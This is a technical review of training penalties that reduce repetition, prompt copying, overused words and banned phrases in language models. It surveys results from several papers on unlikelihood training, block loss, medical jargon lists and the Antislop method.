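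Waiting for the third occurrence filters out many harmless repeats, but many remain in mathematical reasoning. A correct solution may restate a condition of the problem or use the same formula three times. In a variant of the method, OpenAI's GPT-5 reviewed the collected segments before training. It kept those in which the model repeated an error or an unproductive step, and discarded restated conditions, reused formulas and useful algebra. Fewer answers then reached the length limit, and accuracy stayed the same. The review could not add segments that the rules had missed.

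A saved set can also go out of date. He and colleagues collected their loops from the model before training, but training changes which loops it produces. When they collected them from a copy that had already gone through the main training, the same rules yielded more usable segments, and the final model was more accurate and left fewer answers unfinished. However, this requires training the model twice. The sequence-level procedure avoids relying on an outdated set by searching new text at every penalised update.

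### Phrases copied from the prompt

A dialogue model that doesn't repeat itself can still be tedious if it copies its prompt, so Li and colleagues applied separate rules for repetition and copying to generated replies. One penalises the words of any n-gram that occurred earlier in the reply, and the other penalises the words of any n-gram that occurs in the context, which includes the conversation so far and any background text. If the context is "the cat sat on the mat" and the model replies "the cat sat down", the copying rule with n = 3 penalises "the", "cat" and "sat" but not "down".

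Copying from the context is often right. Someone who asks "Where did you buy the red bicycle?" may well hear "I bought the red bicycle in Leeds", and the rule would penalise three words of that answer. The normal amount of copying also depends on the task. In Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset of conversations in which one person consults an encyclopaedia passage, Li and colleagues found that 16% of the n-grams in human replies also appeared in the context. The figure was 0.9% for the long answers in ELI5. The rule penalises every copied phrase and has no target rate, so developers have to control the amount of copying with the weight of the penalty and the length of training.

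The length of the copied phrase helps to separate normal from excessive copying. *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared human and model replies in the same conversations about encyclopaedia passages. On average, 48% of the words in a human reply also appeared in the passage, against 61% to 82% for the models. Only 6.5% of human replies shared a run of 16 tokens with the passage, against 34% to 73% of model replies. A rule that penalises single copied words (n = 1) would therefore penalise nearly half the words in human replies, while one that penalises copied runs of 16 tokens (n = 16) would mostly catch wholesale copying.

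Yang and colleagues argued against penalising every word from the passage, because a good reply needs many of them. They applied the penalty to human-written replies, and at each position they penalised only the passage token that the model rated most probable, provided that it was not the correct one. They also multiplied the penalty by a weight that depends on the candidate's probability p:

β = cos((1 − p)π) + 1

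This is about 0.05 when p is 0.1 and 1.95 when p is 0.9, so nearly all of the pressure falls on confident copying. The most probable passage token can still be an ordinary word such as "of", which would suit an original sentence just as well.

Choosing one candidate per position also keeps candidates from interfering with each other. Zhang's grammar rule can reject several of the 32 most probable tokens at once, and penalising their total probability avoids the interference.

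### Words that the model overuses

For vocabulary, Li and colleagues treat each token the model generates as the candidate at its position, and set the token's weight β according to how much the model overuses it. If a word makes up 2% of the model's text and 1% of human text, β is 0.02 × log(0.02/0.01), or about 0.014.

The formula stays fixed throughout training, but the model's word frequencies change, so Li and colleagues recount them from recent output, such as the preceding 256 batches. If the word in the example falls to 0.015 of the model's text, β drops to about 0.006, and it reaches zero when the model matches the human rate. The rule therefore has a target frequency, unlike the copying rule. Because the count covers past batches, it lags behind the model, and the penalty may continue for a while after the model stops overusing the word.

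The weight tends to be larger for common words. A rare word with a share of 0.0001 in the model's text and 0.00001 in human text is ten times too frequent, yet its β is only 0.00023, about a sixtieth of the weight in the first example. Readers may well find the rare word more irritating, since people notice an overused adjective sooner than a few extra uses of "the". The rule also ignores context, so it penalises an overused word even where it is the best choice, and it misses stock phrases whose individual words are not overused.

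*Antislop* (2025) extends the comparison to phrases. Its software looks for words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases that a model uses far more often than a human corpus does. One configuration bans up to 1,000 two- and three-word phrases in the first round. For each length, it selects the 300 most over-represented phrases that also occur in the human corpus and 200 that never occur there. The separate quota is useful because phrases absent from the human corpus have no finite ratio to rank them by. Users can also add patterns such as "it's not x, it's y", where the construction recurs with different words. The training stage compares chosen and rejected completions instead of using the unlikelihood loss, but the phrases the software finds could also serve as negative candidates.

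## Measured effects on repetition and text quality

Penalising repeated phrases makes a model repeat itself far less often. Researchers have measured large reductions on encyclopaedia articles, dialogue, office documents and fiction, mostly with models from 2019. There is less evidence that readers prefer the resulting text, and the results depend on what they compared it with.

### Continuing Wikipedia articles

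In the September 2019 version of their paper, Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer Transformer (the standard design for language models) on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with more than 100 million words. They used it to generate 100-token continuations of articles not used in training. Their main measure was seq-rep-4, the share of duplicate four-token sequences.

| Training | seq-rep-4, greedy | seq-rep-4, beam search | Distinct words, greedy | Perplexity |
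|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 0.442 | 0.523 | 10,800 | 25.64 |
| Token-level penalty | 0.283 | 0.336 | 13,200 | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level penalty | 0.137 | 0.019 | 13,100 | 25.42 |
| Both penalties | 0.058 | 0.013 | 15,400 | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.006 | – | 19,800 | – |

A 100-token continuation contains 97 four-token sequences. Under greedy decoding, about 43 of them were duplicates after likelihood training and about 6 after training with both penalties. Human text averaged fewer than one duplicate.

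Beam search looped more than greedy decoding before sequence-level training and less afterwards. Once a loop starts, each further repetition is very probable, so a search for the most probable text tends to find loops wherever the model gives them high probability. The sequence-level training used only greedy continuations, so the improvement carried over to a decoding method not used in training.

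The penalties had much less effect on predictions in human text. On the test articles, both penalties together lowered the share of top predictions that repeated a recent word from 62.7% to 55.9%, about halfway to the 48.7% in human text. The sequence-level penalty alone lowered it only to 60.9%, even though it cut looping by more than two thirds. This penalty evidently works mainly after the model has started to continue its own text, which is where training applies it.

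The token-level penalty made perplexity about 5% worse, as expected, since it penalises many words a person could reasonably have written next. The sequence-level penalty alone slightly improved perplexity, but half of the updates in that stage were ordinary likelihood updates. Without a control model trained with those extra updates and no penalty, the improvement is only weak evidence that the penalty itself helped.

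Welleck and colleagues did include a likelihood-trained control when they fine-tuned GPT-2 medium on the same articles.

| Model | seq-rep-4, greedy | Perplexity | Correct next-token predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, unchanged | 0.506 | 20.75 | 43.0% |
| Fine-tuned with likelihood only | 0.460 | 15.82 | 46.4% |
| Fine-tuned with the sequence-level penalty | 0.042 | 18.49 | 44.4% |

They describe the penalised model as maintaining the quality of its predictions. This is true compared with the unchanged GPT-2, but the penalised model's perplexity is 17% higher than that of the copy fine-tuned with likelihood alone. Some of this gap may be because some updates went to the penalty instead of to likelihood training. Either way, a developer who is going to fine-tune a model anyway can expect to lose some predictive accuracy in exchange for fewer loops.

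### The same penalties on other models

In *Multi-aspect Repetition Suppression and Content Moderation of Large Language Models* (2023), Zhang, Sokolov and colleagues fine-tuned BART, a model that reads one text and writes another, to expand bullet points into paragraphs. Their 45,000 training examples came from public Word documents. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on Wikitext-103. In *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021), a master's thesis at the University of Melbourne, Nguyen fine-tuned GPT-2 small on the Harry Potter novels.

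| Experiment | Likelihood only | Token-level penalty | Sequence-level penalty | Both | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welleck and colleagues, own model | 0.442 | 0.283 | 0.137 | 0.058 | 0.006 |
| Zhang and colleagues, BART | 0.506 | 0.394 | 0.059 | – | 0.022 |
| Jiang and colleagues, GPT-2 small | 0.509 | 0.339 | – | 0.144 | 0.011 |
| Nguyen, GPT-2 small | 0.584 | – | – | 0.004 | – |

All four rows give the share of repeated four-token or four-word sequences. The absolute values are not strictly comparable, because the texts differ and Zhang and colleagues used beam search while the others used greedy decoding, but the pattern is consistent. The token-level penalty alone removed between a fifth and just over a third of the repetition, and adding the sequence-level penalty, or using it instead, removed most of it.

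The size of the reduction on BART is uncertain. Another table in the same paper lists a ratio of repeated four-word phrases of only 0.017 for the likelihood-trained model, falling to 0.011 with the token-level penalty. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how this fits with a seq-rep-4 of 0.506, though both tables show less repetition after training. Unlike in Welleck and colleagues' experiment, perplexity improved with the token-level penalty, from 11.79 to 10.20. With so few training examples, the penalty may have helped by preventing overconfidence, but the paper does not test this.

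The learning rate probably accounts for much of the difference between the two results on GPT-2 small. Jiang and colleagues used 0.000001, the reduced rate that kept the output grammatical. They also ran only 1,500 small-batch updates in the sequence-level stage, compared with 10,000 for Welleck and colleagues. The 0.144 that Jiang and colleagues report may therefore understate the penalty's potential effect.

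Nguyen used a rate of 0.001, a thousand times higher. After one pass through the novels, repetition had almost disappeared. After four passes, a sample continuation made sense for about a hundred tokens and then turned into gibberish built from names and fragments of the books. Nguyen's likelihood-only model, also trained for four passes at this rate, repeated a single sentence in its sample but stayed grammatical. The penalty seems to make training more sensitive to its settings. A low repetition score doesn't rule out gibberish, since the model trained with the penalty still scored 0.011 after four passes.

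### Repetition and copying in dialogue

Li and colleagues tested their penalties for repetition and copying by fine-tuning a Transformer that they had pre-trained on about 2.2 billion examples of Reddit discussion. The table gives the share of n-grams that the model copied or repeated under greedy decoding on Wizard of Wikipedia (conversations based on encyclopaedia passages) and ELI5 (long answers to questions).

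| Training | Copied, Wizard of Wikipedia | Repeated, Wizard of Wikipedia | Repeated, ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 0.441 | 0.014 | 0.617 |
| Penalty on copying | 0.229 | 0.037 | 0.322 |
| Penalty on repetition | 0.426 | 0.001 | 0.055 |
| Both penalties | 0.313 | 0.009 | 0.078 |
| Human text | 0.160 | 0.001 | 0.010 |

Each penalty reduced the fault it targeted. The largest change came from the repetition penalty on ELI5, which cut repeated n-grams by 91%, though the answers still had more than five times as much repetition as human answers.

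Penalising one fault could make the other worse. On Wizard of Wikipedia, repetition within replies more than doubled under the penalty on copying. When Li and colleagues switched the same models to beam search, the penalty on repetition increased copying from 0.582 to 0.645, probably because a model discouraged from repeating itself can choose a phrase from its source instead. Under greedy decoding, using both penalties kept both faults below the baseline but reduced each one less than its own penalty did alone.

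On ConvAI2, a dataset of conversations between people playing assigned characters, the combined penalties worked better, cutting copying by 69% (from 0.113 to 0.035) and repetition by 89% (from 0.021 to 0.002). Repetition was already a minor problem before the penalties, perhaps because the replies are short.

Li and colleagues also measured F1, which scores the word overlap between a generated reply and the human reply. On ELI5 the repetition penalty raised F1 from 0.130 to 0.183, presumably because a looping answer uses up its length on a few words. On Wizard of Wikipedia the copying penalty lowered it from 0.368 to 0.346. People also copy from the passage, so a model that avoids copying will sometimes avoid words that the human reply contains.

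### Matching human word frequencies

To measure how well the penalty on overused words worked, Li and colleagues divided the vocabulary into four groups by how often people used each word in ConvAI2. The group of most frequent words makes up 40% of what people wrote there, and the other groups make up 30%, 20% and 10%. The table also includes sampling from the likelihood-trained model with no limit on which tokens it can draw.

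| Method | Perplexity | F1 | Frequent | Medium | Rare | Rarest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 11.4 | 0.199 | 49.1% | 28.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 11.4 | 0.200 | 48.3% | 28.9% | 16.3% | 6.3% |
| Penalty, α = 10 | 11.9 | 0.201 | 45.9% | 32.8% | 15.4% | 5.8% |
| Penalty, α = 100 | 12.5 | 0.190 | 43.0% | 33.5% | 16.3% | 7.1% |
| Penalty, α = 1,000 | 14.4 | 0.174 | 39.9% | 33.9% | 18.8% | 7.3% |
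| Likelihood only, with sampling | 11.4 | 0.141 | 39.4% | 30.2% | 20.1% | 10.1% |
| Human text | – | – | 40.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

As α increased, the model used frequent words less, until its usage matched the human rate. The setting that matched human usage made perplexity 26% worse and lowered F1 by 13%, although Li and colleagues describe the loss in quality as small. Lower values of α worsened these scores less but also reduced the use of frequent words less.

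Most of the probability went to the medium group, which ended up above its human share. The rarest words gained only half a percentage point at the highest setting and lost one point at α = 10. This fits the gradient on generated text, which favours words that are already likely.

Sampling matched all four human shares almost exactly without extra training, so it beat the penalty on this measure. Li and colleagues prefer the penalty because sampling had a much lower F1. However, F1 compares each reply with a single human reply, so a good answer in different words scores badly. Because F1 favours predictable wording, it is poorly suited to comparing a method that encourages variety with one that does not.

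### Sampling, filtering and other training methods

Sampling also prevents most loops. In Welleck and colleagues' experiment, nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 lowered the likelihood-trained model's seq-rep-4 from 0.442 to 0.015, which is lower than both penalties together achieved with greedy decoding. Sampling from the model with both penalties gave 0.0007, well below the human rate of 0.006. The penalty made a useful difference when sampling was more cautious. At a threshold of 0.3, which leaves only the most likely tokens, it reduced repetition from 0.273 to 0.004.

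The case for changing the model is therefore strongest where sampling is unsuitable. Welleck and colleagues give the example of machine translation, where translators usually want the most probable output rather than a varied one. Sampling can also produce more variety than human text has. At a threshold of 0.9, the likelihood-trained model used 26,900 distinct words, compared with 19,800 in human text, and some of that variety probably came from words that did not fit.

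Nguyen compared models trained with and without the penalty across a range of sampling settings. Quality was scored by the overlap between generated text and the real novels, and variety by how much the outputs differed from each other. Settings that improved one score worsened the other, and this trade-off was nearly the same with and without the penalty. On these measures, the penalty offered no advantage over choosing a suitable sampling setting. Nguyen used no human judges, so the result depends on how well the scores reflect what readers notice.

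A developer can also filter the output afterwards. Zhang and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, a network that scores the similarity of two sentences, to delete sentences that closely resembled others in the same paragraph. Their stricter filter lowered the ratio of repeated four-word phrases from 0.017 to 0.013, while the token-level penalty lowered it to 0.011 and scored slightly higher on an automatic measure of quality. The filter's advantage is that it catches some repetitions that use different words.

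Jiang and colleagues compared unlikelihood training with their own loss, which contrasts each penalised token with the correct one, and with SimCTG, which trains the model to keep its internal representations of different positions distinct. SimCTG has its own decoding method, contrastive search, which avoids tokens whose representations resemble those of earlier text.

| Method | Repeated four-token sequences, greedy | Repeated four-token sequences, beam search | Perplexity, 512 tokens | Perplexity, 50 tokens |
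|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 50.9% | 61.7% | 18.01 | 25.95 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 33.9% | 44.8% | 18.93 | 26.63 |
| Token-level and sequence-level unlikelihood | 14.4% | 10.4% | 18.88 | 27.41 |
| SimCTG training | 49.5% | 59.5% | 18.12 | 26.10 |
| Jiang and colleagues' loss | 0.8% | 3.8% | 18.72 | 64.01 |

SimCTG training hardly reduced repetition with ordinary decoding, while unlikelihood training reduced it much more. With contrastive search, however, SimCTG's repetition rate fell to 0.9%, lower than any rate unlikelihood training reached in this comparison.

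The model trained with Jiang and colleagues' loss repeated itself less than the other trained models, and its perplexity on 512-token passages was slightly better than with unlikelihood training. On 50-token passages, its perplexity was more than twice as high. They attribute this increase to a mismatch between the passage lengths used in training and testing, and argue that the quality of the generated text was unaffected. But the mismatch affected the other methods far less, and a model that predicts short texts this badly could be a poor choice for short prompts. They acknowledge that the model still produced an occasional loop.

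### What a lower repetition score proves

The main measure of success in these experiments, seq-rep-4, counts repeated phrases, which is nearly the same thing the sequence-level rule penalises. Lagutin and colleagues calculate their reward directly from it. A lower score on unseen articles is good evidence that the model learned to avoid repeating phrases in general, but no evidence that the text makes sense, because a string of random words would score almost zero.

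Welleck and colleagues found that penalising randomly chosen tokens can reduce repetition, though less than penalising repeated phrases does. On validation articles with greedy decoding, penalising repeated phrases lowered seq-rep-4 from 0.429 to 0.130. Penalising a random 10% of the generated tokens lowered it to 0.253, nearly 60% of that reduction. Part of the benefit may therefore come from making the model less confident in whatever it writes. However, penalising a random 90% of the tokens left seq-rep-4 at 0.434 and halved the number of distinct words.

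The score does not measure factual accuracy, as two continuations that Jiang and colleagues print side by side illustrate. The opening describes a man who married around the year 752. The model trained with unlikelihood made him a vicar of the Church of Scotland and kept returning to the parish of St John's. The model trained with their contrastive loss repeated itself much less but was no more historically accurate. It wrote about dam-building and had Henry VIII, who reigned in the sixteenth century, grant a permission in 758.

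Seq-rep-4 is also computed on one text at a time, so a model could write the same story for every prompt and still score well. Nguyen found that, with greedy decoding, the penalty lowered seq-rep-4 from 0.584 to 0.004, but Self-BLEU, which measures how similar a model's outputs are to each other, rose from 0.65 to 0.78. The stories drifted towards the Ministry of Magic or a return to Hogwarts, whatever the opening.

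The number of distinct words across all outputs rose, however, from 10,800 to 15,400 for Welleck and colleagues' model under greedy decoding, and from about 12,800 to 14,400 for Jiang and colleagues'. The two findings are compatible, since a model can use more distinct words overall while reusing the same phrases from one output to the next. Nguyen's result also comes from a single narrow set of books, on which the likelihood model made four training passes and the penalised model only one. It still shows that repetition within a text and similarity between texts need to be measured separately.

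### What readers preferred

Welleck and colleagues asked crowdworkers to read an opening from Wikipedia with two continuations and choose the more natural one. They also collected fewer judgements from other language researchers, who did not know which model had written which text. All continuations except the nucleus sampling ones were generated with beam search.

| Comparison | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
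|---|---|---|
| Token-level penalty preferred to likelihood only | 17 of 30 | – |
| Sequence-level penalty preferred to likelihood only | 41 of 58, significant | – |
| Both penalties preferred to likelihood only | 41 of 50, significant | – |
| Both penalties preferred to nucleus sampling | 47 of 80 | 30 of 36, significant |
| Both penalties preferred to blocking repeated n-grams | 50 of 84 | 25 of 34, significant |

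People clearly preferred the penalised model to one that loops. This is a weak test, because anyone generating text in practice would use sampling or blocking to prevent loops. Crowdworkers also leaned towards the penalised model over those methods, but differences of that size could easily be chance. If they had no preference, a result at least as lopsided would occur about 15% of the time for sampling and 10% for blocking.

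Welleck and colleagues' claim that human readers prefer their method to the best existing ones rests on 70 judgements by researchers. The researchers may have been better judges than crowdworkers, but they may also have been more sensitive than ordinary readers to the typical faults of sampled text. Crowdworkers are a noisy source, and 61% of them got at least one of two check questions wrong when comparing a human continuation with one from the likelihood-trained model. The results exclude these workers, but the high failure rate suggests that many people were not reading closely.

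Crowdworkers preferred the human continuation to nucleus sampling in 69% of cases, to blocking in 68% and to the model with both penalties in 64%. The model with only the sequence-level penalty tied with human text, 30 to 30, although it repeated itself slightly more than the model with both. With so few judgements, the difference between the two penalised models may be due to chance, but these results don't support the idea that reducing repetition further keeps improving the text.

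Jiang and colleagues' evaluation also suggests that once obvious loops are gone, other qualities decide which text people like. The researchers removed every pair of continuations in which either text was highly repetitive, then had judges compare the remaining pairs. The judges preferred text from the contrastive loss in 48% of cases and text from unlikelihood training in 43%, and rated the latter slightly more coherent. None of these differences was significant, despite the large gap in repetition rates across the full set of outputs.

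Li and colleagues found more positive results in dialogue. In 150 trials on ELI5, judges significantly preferred the answers of the model with the repetition penalty to those of the likelihood-trained model. However, the likelihood-trained model was again very repetitive, repeating 62% of its n-grams.

The test of the vocabulary penalty was more demanding, because both models in each comparison also blocked repeated phrases. Judges read whole conversations and said which partner they would rather talk to at length. They significantly preferred two of the penalised models to the baseline, but not the model with α = 1, which had barely changed, or the one with α = 1,000, which came closest to the human rate of frequent words. Moderate correction seems to have made conversation more interesting, but matching human frequencies did not, and it made the model's predictions worse.

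### Looping in newer models

The models in these experiments are small by current standards. GPT-2 medium, one of the largest, has 345 million parameters. Newer models repeat themselves less to begin with, so the penalty has less repetition to remove and its side effects matter more.

The 2026 results are mixed. Lee and colleagues measured a slight increase in repetition in one of their pruned Llama models, which experiments on the older models gave no reason to expect. The results were better in experiments by He and colleagues on long mathematical reasoning. More recently saved loops improved those results, so the penalty probably contributed. But they also trained the model on when to stop, so their gains do not measure the effect of unlikelihood training alone.

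## Lists of banned words and phrases

Unwanted repetition can be identified from the text itself, but a list of banned words and phrases has to be made in advance. People can write the list by hand, or software can derive it by comparing two kinds of text. Researchers have tried such lists against insults, controversial terms, medical jargon and the stock phrases of machine-written fiction. The listed items usually became rarer, but some of the experiments hardly checked what the model wrote instead, which often matters more.

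### Hostile replies

In *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, He and Glass (2019) wrote a list of 500 hostile sentences, such as "you are stupid", and trained dialogue models not to give them as replies. The models were small recurrent networks, an older design than the Transformer. He and Glass trained one on technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, one on transcribed telephone calls (Switchboard) and one on film subtitles (OpenSubtitles).

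These models hardly ever produced a listed hostile sentence under greedy decoding, so their ordinary output contained little to penalise. He and Glass therefore searched for inputs that would produce one. The search changes one word of the input at a time, keeps whichever word makes the listed sentence most probable, and sweeps through the input up to five times. It found that "i know about photoshop i use skype too but i ca n't buy it" could make the Ubuntu model respond with "you have no money".

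A sentence counts as a hit if the model assigns it, word for word, at least as high a probability as the replies that people gave. For the Ubuntu model, every word must have a probability above about 1.7%. Training then alternates between lowering the probability of the sentence after the input that produced the hit and raising the probability of an ordinary reply, until the sentence is no longer a hit. The search for these inputs runs again on each of 20 passes through the list, so the same banned sentences are paired with new inputs.

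He and Glass minimised log p instead of using the unlikelihood loss. This suits such rare targets, because the unlikelihood loss would have little effect on them. Training also moves on once a sentence is no longer a hit, so it does not keep lowering that sentence's probability indefinitely.

To see whether the effect extended beyond the list, He and Glass wrote 500 more sentences that resembled the listed ones without matching them, such as "you are so stupid". They also tried adding 2,000 machine-generated paraphrases to the training list.

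| Dataset | Listed sentences hit, before | Listed, after | Held-out sentences hit, before | Held-out, after | Held-out, after training with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 16.4% | 0% | 12.6% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Switchboard | 27.8% | 3.8% | 27.6% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| OpenSubtitles | 40.7% | 5.8% | 36.6% | 12.2% | 6.0% |

(The Switchboard figures use a looser test, based on the average over the words in a sentence.)

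The training also worked on sentences outside the list, though less well, and the paraphrases removed most of the difference. The held-out sentences were an easy test, since some differ from a listed one by a single word. Perplexity rose by less than 5% on Ubuntu and Switchboard in these runs. On OpenSubtitles it rose by 10% with the original list, but a run with 500 paraphrases ended slightly below the starting value, so the effect on perplexity there is uncertain.

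A hit also depends on a search for the worst possible input. The falling hit rates therefore show that it became harder to make the models produce insults, but they are little evidence of how often the models would insult someone in an ordinary conversation. The models' ordinary replies barely changed, and the ten best replies from beam search before and after training overlapped by more than 90%.

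The main side effect came from penalising the harmless words in hostile sentences. Penalising "i hate you" also penalises "i" and "you", and in some runs frequent words from the list became improbable even in normal text. He and Glass therefore exempted six common words and the end-of-sentence marker, so that only "hate" is penalised in this example. Even then, almost every other word in the hostile sentences lost probability. He and Glass would have preferred the model to avoid only "take my revenge" in "i shall take my revenge".

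### Replies that are merely dull

The same paper also addresses replies such as "I don't know", which are inoffensive but tedious when a model gives them to everyone. He and Glass could not find an automatic test for dullness, so they penalised frequency instead. They fix a threshold in advance, and any reply that makes up a larger share of the model's recent output becomes a negative example. The list of penalised replies therefore changes as the model's output changes.

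With a threshold of 1%, the most common reply on Switchboard fell from 37.4% of the model's output to 9.8%, close to the 10.0% in human conversation. On OpenSubtitles it fell from 20% to 3.1%, still well above the human rate of 0.47%.

The marker that ends a sentence was again a problem because it appears in every negative example. Penalizing it taught the models not to stop, so they produced long, ungrammatical replies. Removing the penalty made replies extremely short, so He and Glass settled on a tenth of the normal penalty.

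The new replies were more varied but not always relevant. When a caller describing her cats said "now these are long haired", the original model answered "i do n't know" and the retrained one answered "i 've been in a very very good shape". Evaluators still preferred the retrained Switchboard model in 36% of comparisons and the original in 18%, with the rest tied. He and Glass report a significant preference for the retrained model on all three datasets, but on OpenSubtitles the figures were 22.6% and 19.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with only 300 samples.

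Li, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation*, argue that frequency is a poor measure of how generic a reply is. Penalising frequent replies misses rare generic ones and encourages rare replies that mean nothing. They instead train the main model to differ from a second model that produces a generic reply to each input.

### Block loss

Writing software can repeat or elaborate on offensive material in a user's notes. To prevent this, Zhang, Sokolov and colleagues (2023) propose a penalty called block loss in *Joint Repetition Suppression and Content Moderation of Large Language Models*, a retitled revision of their paper on turning bullet points into paragraphs. Block loss works like the sequence-level penalty on repetition, but it applies to phrases of 2 to 10 tokens in the model's text that appear on a list collected beforehand. Training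 with it takes 530 seconds per 100 updates, compared with 25 for ordinary training.

As written, the formula never penalises a listed word that is a single token, because it only covers phrases of two or more tokens. A programmer who wants to ban such words would need to start the range of phrase lengths at one.

The number of outputs containing a listed phrase fell 29%, from 119 to 84. One possible reason so many remained is that half the samples in this experiment contained listed phrases. If training used the same mix, its likelihood updates were teaching the model to write the phrases that the block loss penalised.

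Zhang and colleagues do not report how many phrases the list contained or how many outputs they tested, so the 84 could be a large or a small share. They compared the model with one that had no sequence-level training, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of the list from that of the extra training. They also give no perplexity, grammar or quality scores for the model with block loss, although they give all three for their models trained against repetition.

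In the one printed example, the model trained with block loss avoids a listed word but changes the meaning of the text. The user's outline says that abortion is illegal in Malta, and the baseline model's output says so plainly. "Abortion" is on the list, and the model trained with block loss writes instead that it is illegal "to carry out an unplanned pregnancy without the consent of the mother". It also writes that in other countries pregnancies "are terminated after the fetus is delivered", where the outline says "before". This output still counts as a success when the measure is the number of listed phrases.

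On generated text, the penalty does not provide a correct replacement for the banned word. If the user asks about a subject with only one ordinary name, the model may have no good alternative.

### A jargon list from a classifier

In *Paragraph-level Simplification of Medical Texts*, Devaraj, Wallace and colleagues (2021) wanted BART to rewrite technical abstracts in plain English. They collected 4,459 pairs of technical and plain-language passages from the Cochrane Library, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, and derived their banned list from the differences between the two kinds of passage.

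First, they trained a logistic regression classifier to tell the two kinds of text apart. It gives every token a weight and adds up the weights according to how often each token occurs. A negative total indicates a technical text and a positive total a plain one, and the classifier was right about 93% of the time. Every token with a negative weight then went on the list. A token with weight w received the penalty weight

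exp(|w|/2) / Σ exp(|w|/2)

where the sum runs over the whole list, so that all the penalty weights add up to one. An α of 100 then multiplied the total.

The most heavily penalised items included "0", "%", "95", "CI" (the abbreviation for a confidence interval) and punctuation marks, rather than difficult words. The formula gives "0" about seven times the penalty of "bias". Abstracts report statistics and plain summaries mostly leave them out, so numbers were the easiest clue for the classifier.

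During training, BART was given the human-written summaries, and the penalty applied only where a listed token was the model's top choice. Each position therefore had at most one candidate, so candidates could not interfere with each other. But the penalty also stopped once a token ranked second, and the finished system used nucleus sampling, which can still pick a second-ranked token. The formula also does not exempt the correct next token, so where a plain summary contained "0", the penalty lowered that token's probability while the likelihood term raised it.

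Devaraj and colleagues measured reading level with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the American school grade needed to follow a text. BLEU measures overlap with the human summary.

| Text | Reading grade | BLEU | Four-token sequences copied from the abstract | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical abstract | 14.42 | – | – | 492 |
| Human plain summary | 13.11 | – | 14% | 255 |
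| BART, no penalty | 13.44 | 0.44 | 79% | 228 |
| BART, medical list | 11.97 | 0.39 | 49% | 164 |
| BART, news list | 12.51 | 0.43 | 66% | 201 |
| BART, both lists | 12.26 | 0.40 | 59% | 174 |

The medical list lowered the reading grade by about one and a half years and made the model copy less. It also made the summaries 28% shorter. Devaraj and colleagues suggest they were shorter because the penalty discouraged the model from copying statistics. Leaving out statistics simplifies a summary for some readers, but it can also remove the main result of a study.

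It is less clear that the vocabulary became plainer. The Flesch-Kincaid formula uses only the length of words and sentences, and adds 0.39 of a grade for each extra word in the average sentence. Going by the reported averages, sentences shrank from about 27 tokens to 23, which could account for most of the improvement in reading grade. Devaraj and colleagues also devised a measure of technical style, based on the probability that a model trained on scientific papers assigns to the wording. This measure separated abstracts from plain summaries better than the reading grade did, but training against the medical list left it unchanged at 0.55.

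They built the news list the same way from Newsela, a collection of news articles rewritten for different reading levels. Their table shows that it significantly lowered the reading grade, from 13.44 to 12.51, although their text says it did not. The list worked less well than the medical one, probably because a model that summarises medical research rarely produces the words on it. It also lowered BLEU less.

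Strengthening the penalty by raising α made the summaries shorter and more readable but less informative, and from 1,000 upwards the text became much less coherent. The model misspelled the names of drugs and diseases, repeated itself, and invented dates up to which the evidence was current. All of these faults also occurred at lower values of α, and the invented dates have another cause too, since many of the human summaries contain a date that the abstract lacks.

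### A penalty on long words

*Medical Text Simplification* (Flores, Huang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the jargon list with the Flesch-Kincaid formula. It penalised the model's top choice at each position in proportion to that word's reading grade. For a single word, the standard formula depends only on the number of syllables, and gives about −3.4 for one syllable, 8 for two and 32 for four. "Information" would therefore receive a heavy penalty, while "stent", which many patients would need explained, would receive none. Taken literally, the loss rewards one-syllable words, because their grade is negative.

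This penalty alone led the model to make things up, so Flores and colleagues added a consistency penalty, which applies when the model's top choice is a name, date or similar item that appears in neither the source nor the human summary. They trained BART on the Cochrane data and had GPT-4 check 50 summaries from each model for factual inconsistencies.

| Training | Reading grade | Summaries with an inconsistency |
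|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 12.19 | 10 of 50 |
| Devaraj and colleagues' penalty | 11.02 | 15 of 50 |
| Readability penalty only | 8.74 | 41 of 50 |
| Consistency penalty only | 11.86 | 16 of 50 |
| Both penalties | 8.00 | 27 of 50 |

Adding the consistency penalty cut the number of faulty summaries by a third without raising the reading grade, but there were still nearly three times as many as with likelihood training alone. GPT-4 judged the summaries strictly, and Flores and colleagues consider some of the errors minor. They attribute the rest to a difference in copying. The likelihood-trained model copied 53% of its four-token sequences from the source, which keeps a summary accurate, while the model with both penalties copied 16%. A model that can't use the source's wording has to produce its own, and the readability penalty doesn't keep that wording accurate.

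The reading grade also proved a poor guide to what people found readable. Evaluators compared 30 summaries from the model with both penalties, and 30 from GPT-4, which had no special training for the task, against the likelihood-trained model's summaries. They found the penalised model's summary more readable in 43% of cases and GPT-4's in 93%, even though GPT-4's average reading grade was 9.97, nearly two grades worse than the penalised model's. The evaluators hardly agreed with each other about the penalised model, so the 43% is rough, but the gap between the two systems is large.

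### Stock phrases in fiction

*Antislop* draws its list from the words and phrases that a model overuses compared with human writers. In 2,000 pieces of creative writing by Gemma-3-12B, one of Google's open models, the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as common as in human writing. The overused words vary by model but overlap a good deal. For example, "flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 66 of 67 models.

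The training method is called Final Token Preference Optimization, or FTPO. Each example contains a story up to the point where a listed phrase began, the first token of that phrase, and several other tokens that the model also considered plausible there. After "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token might be "Elara" and the alternatives "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". Each alternative contributes a loss of

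log(1 + exp(m − (alternative logit − rejected logit)))

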